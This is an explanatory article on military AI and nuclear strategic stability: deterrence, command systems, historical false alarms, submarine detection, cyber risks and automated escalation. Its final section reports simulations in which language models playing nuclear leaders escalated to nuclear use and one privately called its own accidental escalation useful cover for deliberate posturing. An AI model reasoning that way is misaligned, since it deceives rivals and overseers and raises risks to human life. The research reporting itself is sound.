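# AI and strategic stability between major powers: crisis communication and limits on military AI

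## Strategic stability, military AI and confidence-building measures

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or feels driven to build up its forces in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s and early 1960s, with bombers and ballistic missiles in mind. Newer military technologies, most recently artificial intelligence (AI), have reopened the question of what upsets this stability. Armed forces now use AI to sift intelligence, propose targets and steer vehicles, and nuclear-armed governments have begun to discuss whether such systems could help start a war that none of them wants. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

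### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

Under nuclear deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. This threat depends on the state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on road-mobile launchers provide this capability because they are hard to find. Acton (2013) points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every nuclear-armed state has at least one of these, even though such weapons are generally less accurate and carry smaller payloads.

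The size of a nuclear arsenal does not determine whether it can survive an attack. If a state had 600 warheads and its enemy could destroy 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack, 30 would remain. Whether those 30 are enough to deter the enemy depends on how many its missile defences could stop, whether anyone with the authority to order their use survives, and whether the order gets through. Acton notes that rivals of the United States worry that precise conventional missiles could also destroy their nuclear forces before launch, and that missile defences could intercept whatever is left.

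The theory of crisis stability, which the economist Thomas Schelling set out at length in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explains why vulnerable arsenals are dangerous. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's, striking first brings a real advantage, and each government knows that its rival knows this too. In a severe crisis, a government that would rather not fight may therefore decide that waiting is riskier than attacking, simply because it expects the other side to reach the same conclusion. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A crisis is stable when neither side has, or believes it has, such a reason to strike first.

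Arms-race stability concerns the same fear in peacetime. A government that doubts its forces would survive can build more or different ones, and its rival may take the build-up for preparation to attack. Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. Within minutes or days, a frightened state can use its weapons or raise their alert level. China raised its alert level in October 1969, when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, a state can move existing weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike the summer before. Over years, a state can enlarge its arsenal.

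Governments do not all mean the same thing by "strategic stability". Acton found that Russian officials included the balance of conventional forces in the term, and that many Chinese writers doubted whether the concept fitted a relationship as unequal as that between China and the United States. Critics have objected that wars start over politics, not the characteristics of missiles. Acton agrees, but replies that the concept requires only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, nobody should feel pushed into using nuclear weapons out of fear that someone else is about to.

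A harder objection to proposals for making crises safer is that nuclear powers do not always want stability, because they find some of the danger useful. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, recalls that in July 1961 he advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons in a war over Berlin. He thought the first detonations should raise the shared risk until Moscow backed down. The United States had promised to defend allies against larger conventional forces, and the danger of nuclear war, which stability is supposed to remove, makes such a promise more credible.

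### Nuclear command, control and communications

A second strike requires nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as well as surviving weapons. NC3 consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The American system, which is the best documented, comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design.

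In the US nuclear command system, satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of its launch, and ground radars then track it. Officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the main safeguard at this stage, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Warning must come from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one type of sensor cannot trigger an alarm by itself. The president decides how to respond, conferring with advisers through command posts on the ground or in aircraft. The order then travels as a coded message over land lines, radio and satellite links to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out. All of this may have to happen very fast, because an intercontinental missile can reach the United States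 in less than thirty minutes.

The whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) chain must ensure that weapons always fire when the president orders it, even after a nuclear attack has wrecked much of the network, and that they never fire by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. The two demands conflict because measures that make a launch easier to carry out under attack tend to make an unauthorised one easier too. An enemy could also cripple a second strike without damaging any warheads, by blinding the satellites or cutting the communication links, which is why US defence officials have warned that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory.

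### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government may deliberately escalate a war because it expects to gain, and its enemy can try to deter it. Most of the concern about military AI involves inadvertent and accidental escalation, which threats do not deter. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND monograph on managing escalation, gives the standard account of both.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act intensifies a conflict by crossing a line it did not know the other side had. For example, in late 1950, US-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. Washington had considered but dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the signal. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

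Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows because of a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, for example, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Inadvertent escalation and accidents require different remedies. To prevent inadvertent escalation, a state has to explain where its red lines are, which it may be reluctant to do if the explanation reveals a weakness. To prevent accidents, it needs reliable equipment, trained operators and procedures that catch mistakes. In practice, both can overlap with deliberate choice, as when a leader decides to retaliate because of a false report.

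### What armed forces use AI for

AI is a loose term. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses it for any computational technique that lets machines solve complex problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting images, processing language or controlling a robot through a multi-step task. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, but most military AI is not in autonomous weapons.

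Intelligence analysis was among the early military uses of AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began by applying AI to drone footage, and US forces tested it in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that these experiments reduced harm to civilians and reported that harm increased after AI was introduced. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

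The best-known case involves targeting. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and command software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. These figures do not show how many strikes would have taken place without AI. The pace did not bring victory, and nearly nine months later Iran was still hitting American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success.

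The same war provides an example of AI decision support, which is software that presents options or recommendations to the people in charge. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits AI with shortening the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. It also warns of harmful consequences, including strategic ones, if analysts do not know when to question the AI's recommendations.

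Ukraine has been the main proving ground for uncrewed vehicles, and semi-autonomous drones are now common enough there that their failings are well known. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

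Cyber operations are harder to document because states hide them. For nuclear forces, the discussion is still hypothetical. Cortino and Murphy warn that attackers could use AI to corrupt sensor data or orders inside NC3, or to harass parts of the system in a way that a government interprets as the start of a larger attack. That government might also blame the wrong state.

Almost all the public evidence comes from conventional war, and the Iranian case comes from a war against a country without nuclear weapons. States keep their nuclear uses of AI secret. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) consider it clear that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, but they assume it is used mainly for support, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators.

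### Nuclear arms control in 2026

These systems are arriving as the agreements that restrained nuclear arsenals lapse. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, recounts that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States did not reply and said it would seek a new and improved treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking. No treaty has replaced New START, and the two largest arsenals have no binding limits. The treaty had also required both sides to declare their deployments, so outside analysts lost a source of official figures they relied on.

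Kristensen and Korda, who compile the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) annual estimates, estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all Russian or American. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the warheads available for use. China's arsenal grew from roughly 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. China may also have begun to keep a few warheads, perhaps up to 34, with its operational forces, and it is developing an early-warning system. Together, these changes seem to Kristensen and Korda to be an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

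American concern about this build-up, together with Russia's war in Ukraine, helped to block an extension of New START, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work among three nuclear "peers". That word overstates the size of China's arsenal. Even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). But even if China does not catch up, a limit that satisfies Washington against Moscow alone may no longer satisfy it against Moscow and Beijing together.

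The wider treaty system is also under strain. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, who meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail to produce one, after a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how diplomats changed the draft in search of a compromise. They removed a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, along with language on a successor to New START, but expanded the passages on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and confidence-building measures.

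### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Arms control agreements limit the weapons states may have or how they may use them. New START, for example, capped the number of strategic nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without changing its forces.

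Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) applies this distinction to the arrangements that the United States and China announced in September. The talks and the incident channel would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. She concludes that they are confidence-building measures and should be judged by whether they reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. She explains that the two governments might accept these measures but nothing stronger because both worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons, but both also see large military advantages in it and do not want to fall behind.

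The channel should therefore not be faulted if it fails to slow an arms race, and it would not limit anything even if it succeeded. Such measures can also backfire. *Dangerous Thresholds* cautions that steps to prevent inadvertent escalation may signal a reluctance to risk a more violent war, and so tempt an adversary to escalate on purpose.

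## How military AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous

Specialists worry that AI could make a nuclear crisis harder to manage even if people make every launch decision, because it could change how long they have to decide and what they believe about the enemy. This worries specialists more than a machine that decides by itself to launch, which is where public discussion tends to begin. Perry World House observes that governments have found the machine-launch scenario easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

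Little of the AI now entering the American armed forces is in nuclear systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving planning, intelligence analysis and office work priority over nuclear uses, although some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). AI in conventional forces can still affect nuclear forces because the two forces share equipment, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) gives two examples: American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

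### Less time to decide

Because AI shortens the kill chain, one side in a war between nuclear powers might lose in hours the radars and missile batteries that it would once have lost over days or weeks. Its leaders would have only those hours to judge whether the enemy was fighting a conventional battle or clearing the way for a nuclear strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that this time pressure makes misperception and overreaction more likely. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, because officials may lack the time to check even when they understand the software. AI is also much better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out what an enemy government intends, which is what a leader in a nuclear crisis most needs to know.

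Chinese analysts have similar concerns. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, warns that the battlefield could move too fast for human commanders to follow, or could "seduce" them, so that an isolated incident grows into a confrontation that neither China nor the United States can easily contain.

AI does not make missiles fly faster, and warning times were already short in the Cold War. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), infrared satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes of warning, but a 1960s radar system that watched for launches from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven. On 3 October 1979, a warning system falsely reported such a launch off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning, and it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four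 or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

AI could shorten the period before any launch, when governments exchange messages and try to find out what has happened. This would lead to nuclear use only if the pace of the fighting convinced national leaders that waiting was dangerous and they had weapons they could fire at once. Russia and the United States have such weapons, while China and India have typically stored most warheads away from their launchers in peacetime. Distance also matters, because missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive much sooner than missiles between continents. The two countries' conflict of May 2025 escalated within days to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

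AI in early warning and surveillance could also give leaders more time to decide, which Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. If software cut the analysis of warning data from five minutes to one, a president would gain four minutes, unless military planners responded by expecting the decision four minutes sooner. Procedures will therefore matter at least as much as processing speed, and armed forces change them slowly.

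### False alarms and shared errors

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus*, SIPRI (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may increase the risks from both errors. One reason is that machine-learning models find patterns in past data, and nobody has data from a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train a model on tests and simulations, and could not be sure how it would behave in conditions these did not include.

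How far officers should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the relationship:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any day. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million, a billion such days would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm on an ordinary day would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

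Now suppose that a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 10,000. A billion such days would include 100,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 99,000, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. False alarms would be no more frequent than before, but officers would have good reason to believe a false alarm when it occurred.

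A second sensor can correct the mistake, provided that it does not share the first one's faults. With the same invented numbers for both sensors, the chance that an attack is under way would be:

| What the sensors show | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm, with no second sensor to check | 1% | 91% |
| One raises an alarm, an independent second one shows nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
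| Two independent sensors both raise an alarm | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Two sensors raise an alarm, but the second always repeats the first one's errors and detections | 1% | 91% |

Dual phenomenology, the American two-source rule, guards against false alarms by requiring two independent types of sensor, such as infrared and radar, to detect an attack. AI could weaken that protection without anyone changing the rule. If one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, or if engineers train two models on the same simulations, a single mistake can produce both alarms. On an ordinary day, officers who believed the alarms were independent would be almost certain of an attack when its real probability was about 1 per cent.

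### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that staff at other command centres noticed within a minute that the sensors did not match the display. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the screen. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, the alarm prompted ten fighters to launch, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

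Other accounts of that night are less reassuring. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews going on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that no US nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert.

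On 3 and 6 June 1980, a NORAD computer inserted the digit 2 into routine messages that should have contained only zeros, so command centres received reports of 2 and then 200 incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors showed no attack, and each alarm lasted about three minutes, according to *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980). Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. One remedy was a secure telephone line between the command centres, so that people could override a false warning from the computers.

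The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged this a false alarm and did not report an attack, reasoning that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Relations were unusually bad that year, so his superiors might well have believed a warning. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a top-secret US review's conclusion that Washington may have inadvertently put the relationship "on a hair trigger".

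A machine would not necessarily have done worse in every case. In 1979 and 1980, people caught the errors by comparing the displays with the sensor data, and a well-designed program could make that comparison faster. But its designers would have had to foresee that a display might show data that came from no sensor. Petrov asked whether the attack made sense as a human plan, which is harder to automate. A program designed to relay any confident detection would have relayed this one. His reasoning was not foolproof, though, since a real attack on a country's leaders might begin with only a few missiles.

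Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such tension corresponds to the higher prior chance of attack in the invented example.

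These alarms also show that the example's rate of one false alarm in about 274 years is optimistic. The American system produced at least five between October 1979 and June 1980, or one every seven weeks. At that rate, even using the example's invented figure for the likelihood of attack in a crisis, an alarm would mean only about a 0.5 per cent chance that an attack was under way.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the experts who worry about AI in NC3 also think it could improve early warning. Software that checks for contradictions between sensors might have dismissed the false attack warning of 1979 within seconds, and a model trained on cloud reflections might have recognised the ones that caused the 1983 false alarm. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances for disaster. But each remaining false alarm would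 be more convincing, and it would take centuries of operation to confirm that a system errs on only one day in 100,000.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technological advances were making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. Much of the concern is about how many images satellites now take. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two French satellites of the late 1980s and early 1990s with the company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites. The French satellites could photograph a site once a day and show details of ten metres. The SkySats pass over a site six times a day on average and show details of half a metre. Planet intends to reach 30 passes a day.

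Human analysts cannot examine all of this material, but machine learning can search it for the shape or movement of a missile launcher. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that an attacker does not need a launcher's exact position, because it can use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. If AI makes that area much smaller, the attacker needs far fewer warheads.

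The defender can enlarge the search area again fairly easily. Even 30 satellite passes a day would leave an average gap of 48 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 32 kilometres. Crews can also drive at night or under cloud, hide beneath netting and deploy decoys. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) concluded that pessimistic studies had assumed armies would operate their launchers badly. In its model, which combined several types of sensor, including space-based radar, simple changes in how crews operated were enough to keep the missiles survivable.

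Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine sonar readings with faint magnetic disturbances and faint surface wakes. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) nonetheless expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Algorithms can extract only so much from noisy or deliberately deceptive data. New sensors also help the defender more than the attacker, because a country can install and guard them more easily near its own coast. This matters for Russia and China, which keep their submarines in protected waters close to home. American submarines rely on hiding across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

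Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies most often cited as threats to submarines. Sanchez found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar signals, could improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others expect faster change. Asia Times cites a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and mentions Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, responded that this would require several layers of connected sensors. China is trying to build such a network, with devices from the seabed to space and an AI layer that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain".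 In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that the network was still at the research and prototype stage. He thinks full transparency is unlikely because communication under water is so difficult, but he expects China's efforts to threaten American undersea superiority over time.

A disarming strike would also have to succeed against all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. The AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* treats the danger as serious, but the requirements it lists are daunting. The attacker must prevent the enemy from launching on warning, and find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers within minutes. In another example with invented numbers, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the outcomes are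 independent. At the same odds, its chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers is below 1 per cent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one survivor could make the attack catastrophic for the attacker.

The attacker's missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived the first strike. AI might help the defences tell warheads from decoys, but engineers would need reliable data on the decoys, which the enemy has a strong incentive to falsify. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025), which introduces a collection of studies on these technologies, describes American prospects of limiting the damage from a major rival's retaliation as "poor and declining".

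That judgment applies best to large, varied arsenals. Chernavskikh and Palayer think smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Large arsenals have also had temporary weaknesses. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines as they passed through narrow waters, although never good enough for a disarming strike. Most of the reassuring forecasts assume the defender will have time to adapt, and Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change the calculation.

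Fear of a disarming strike may cause trouble before any state is able to carry one out. Serious doubt about whether its forces would survive is enough to change a defender's behaviour, even though an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success before trying. Qi describes the result as a "use it or lose it" dilemma for the weaker side. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that concern about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's build-up.

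The danger of this fear depends on how the defender responds. Building decoys or quieter submarines gives no one a new reason to attack, but the risk of war rises if the defender prepares to launch on warning or plans to destroy satellites early in a crisis so that its launchers can move unseen. Attacks on nuclear forces do not automatically lead to nuclear use, however. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone strikes among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. The Ukrainian attacks never threatened most of Russia's second-strike capability.

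### Cyber operations inside nuclear command systems

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and also the hardest to assess. AI could help an attacker find flaws in software, disable warning systems or delay orders. Even a short delay might give the attacker more time to hunt for mobile missiles and submarines.

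A spy who copies data from a warning network often has the access needed to damage it, so investigators cannot easily tell espionage from sabotage. A state that discovers an intrusion may therefore assume it is sabotage. Investigators might have weeks to find out in peacetime, but in a crisis leaders would have to consider that the intrusion was the opening move of a first strike. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* suggests that states might eventually threaten or use military force to stop such cyberattacks.

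An AI-assisted attack could cause nuclear escalation even if the attacker isn't targeting nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may want only to win a conventional battle, while the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were at risk. An AI agent with permission to spread through connected networks could also reach such a system without a specific order. The escalation would then be accidental instead of inadvertent.

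For any of this to happen, an intruder must first get into an NC3 network, and these are probably among the best protected networks that states have. They include redundant links, different kinds of software and some equipment that may not be digital. The victim must then notice the intrusion and blame a nuclear rival, and its leaders must conclude that they would lose the ability to retaliate if they waited. A submarine force makes that conclusion less likely. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

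An attacker has reasons for restraint. It cannot test malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and it cannot know in advance whether the code would stop a launch. AI may also help defenders find and repair flaws first. It is unclear whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. Some experts want states to agree not to interfere with one another's nuclear command, control and communications systems.

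### Automated defences that react to each other

Two automated systems can each work as intended and still produce a dangerous result together. Suppose one country's software puts air-defence batteries on alert whenever enemy drones gather near the border, and the other country's software sends up more drones whenever it detects batteries on alert. Each rule is a reasonable precaution, but each side's response triggers the other's. If each reaction takes ten seconds, there will be thirty reactions in five minutes, possibly before a senior officer on either side understands what started the exchange. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that escalation could emerge from interactions among automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information, without any AI deciding to start a conflict.

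The usual comparison comes from finance. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that erased hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. An automatic safeguard halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. No authority can impose a similar pause on two hostile armed forces, as an exchange can on everyone who trades there.

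A version of this worry predates modern AI. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own, setting off a "chain reaction". The National Security Archive records that one official would not rule it out, and could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. In 1980 people were involved at every stage of this process, and automation would remove some of them.

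A loop of this kind can develop only if both governments have authorised automatic responses, each response is visible and looks threatening to the other side, and the exchange moves too fast for people to interrupt. It would become nuclear only if it spread from drones and air defences to forces that now require human authorisation to fire. The more likely result is a clash between uncrewed vehicles or a sudden rise in alert levels, which leaders would have to interpret under pressure. Commanders can reduce the risk by limiting what their systems may do without approval, or by programming them to wait after a certain number of exchanges. But a system that waits may lose the engagement if the other side's system keeps responding.

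### Could AI make deterrence more stable?

Some of the same technologies could remove reasons to strike first. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a few large satellites in high orbit now provide early warning and strategic communications. Large constellations of small satellites in low orbit could replace them, and an enemy would find it much harder to blind a country by destroying hundreds of satellites than a handful. New technology could also help states deceive anyone looking for their missiles. A government that trusts its warning and expects its weapons to survive can wait, and may be more willing to negotiate limits.

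This argument works best if both sides gain the same security, and not everyone thinks they should. Lieber and Press, for example, concluded from the growing vulnerability of nuclear arsenals that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

Even a government that wanted only better protection would have trouble proving it, because the satellites and software that support ordinary military operations can also help track mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran expect that the satellite constellations the United States and China are now building for conventional purposes could make each government doubt whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack by the other.

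## What simulated crises show about AI models and human judgment

Nobody has yet been able to study leaders using modern AI in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from simulations. In some experiments, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play national leaders or advise them. In others, people make a military judgement and then decide whether to accept a machine's advice.

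### Language models as nuclear-armed leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

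On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored every action but showed the models only the descriptions. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a big enough lead won the game.

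In 20 of the 21 games, at least one model crossed the line that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Payne's count appears to include two options above the line that only threaten a strategic strike, so actual use may have been somewhat less common. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2.

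The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back off. In the 28 cases where a model went past the nuclear-use line and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only four times.

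GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear-use line more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it crossed the line 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns it crossed the line every time and won six out of eight. In one of these, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

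The deadline games also had more alarming stories. Players were told in one that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their government and "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. His results are good evidence that a model's restraint can disappear under pressure, but weaker evidence that the deadline alone was responsible.

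The simulated accidents resemble the AI incidents that Washington and Beijing want to discuss through their new channel. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side responsible knew the escalation was unintended, though it could say so in a public statement. But in several games, Claude privately reasoned that its own accident was useful, once because it might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A rival that suspects this kind of reasoning has reason to doubt a genuine explanation.

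### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. A player that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and threats of a strategic strike gained little until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Never conceding was therefore a sensible way to play, and a model that did so might still have advised a real government differently.

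In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, describe a test that supports the same conclusion. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after the analysts gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

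League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they consider "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference could matter as much as the objectives.

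The rules cannot fully explain how the models behaved, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliance leadership, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats to destroy cities, while the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling.

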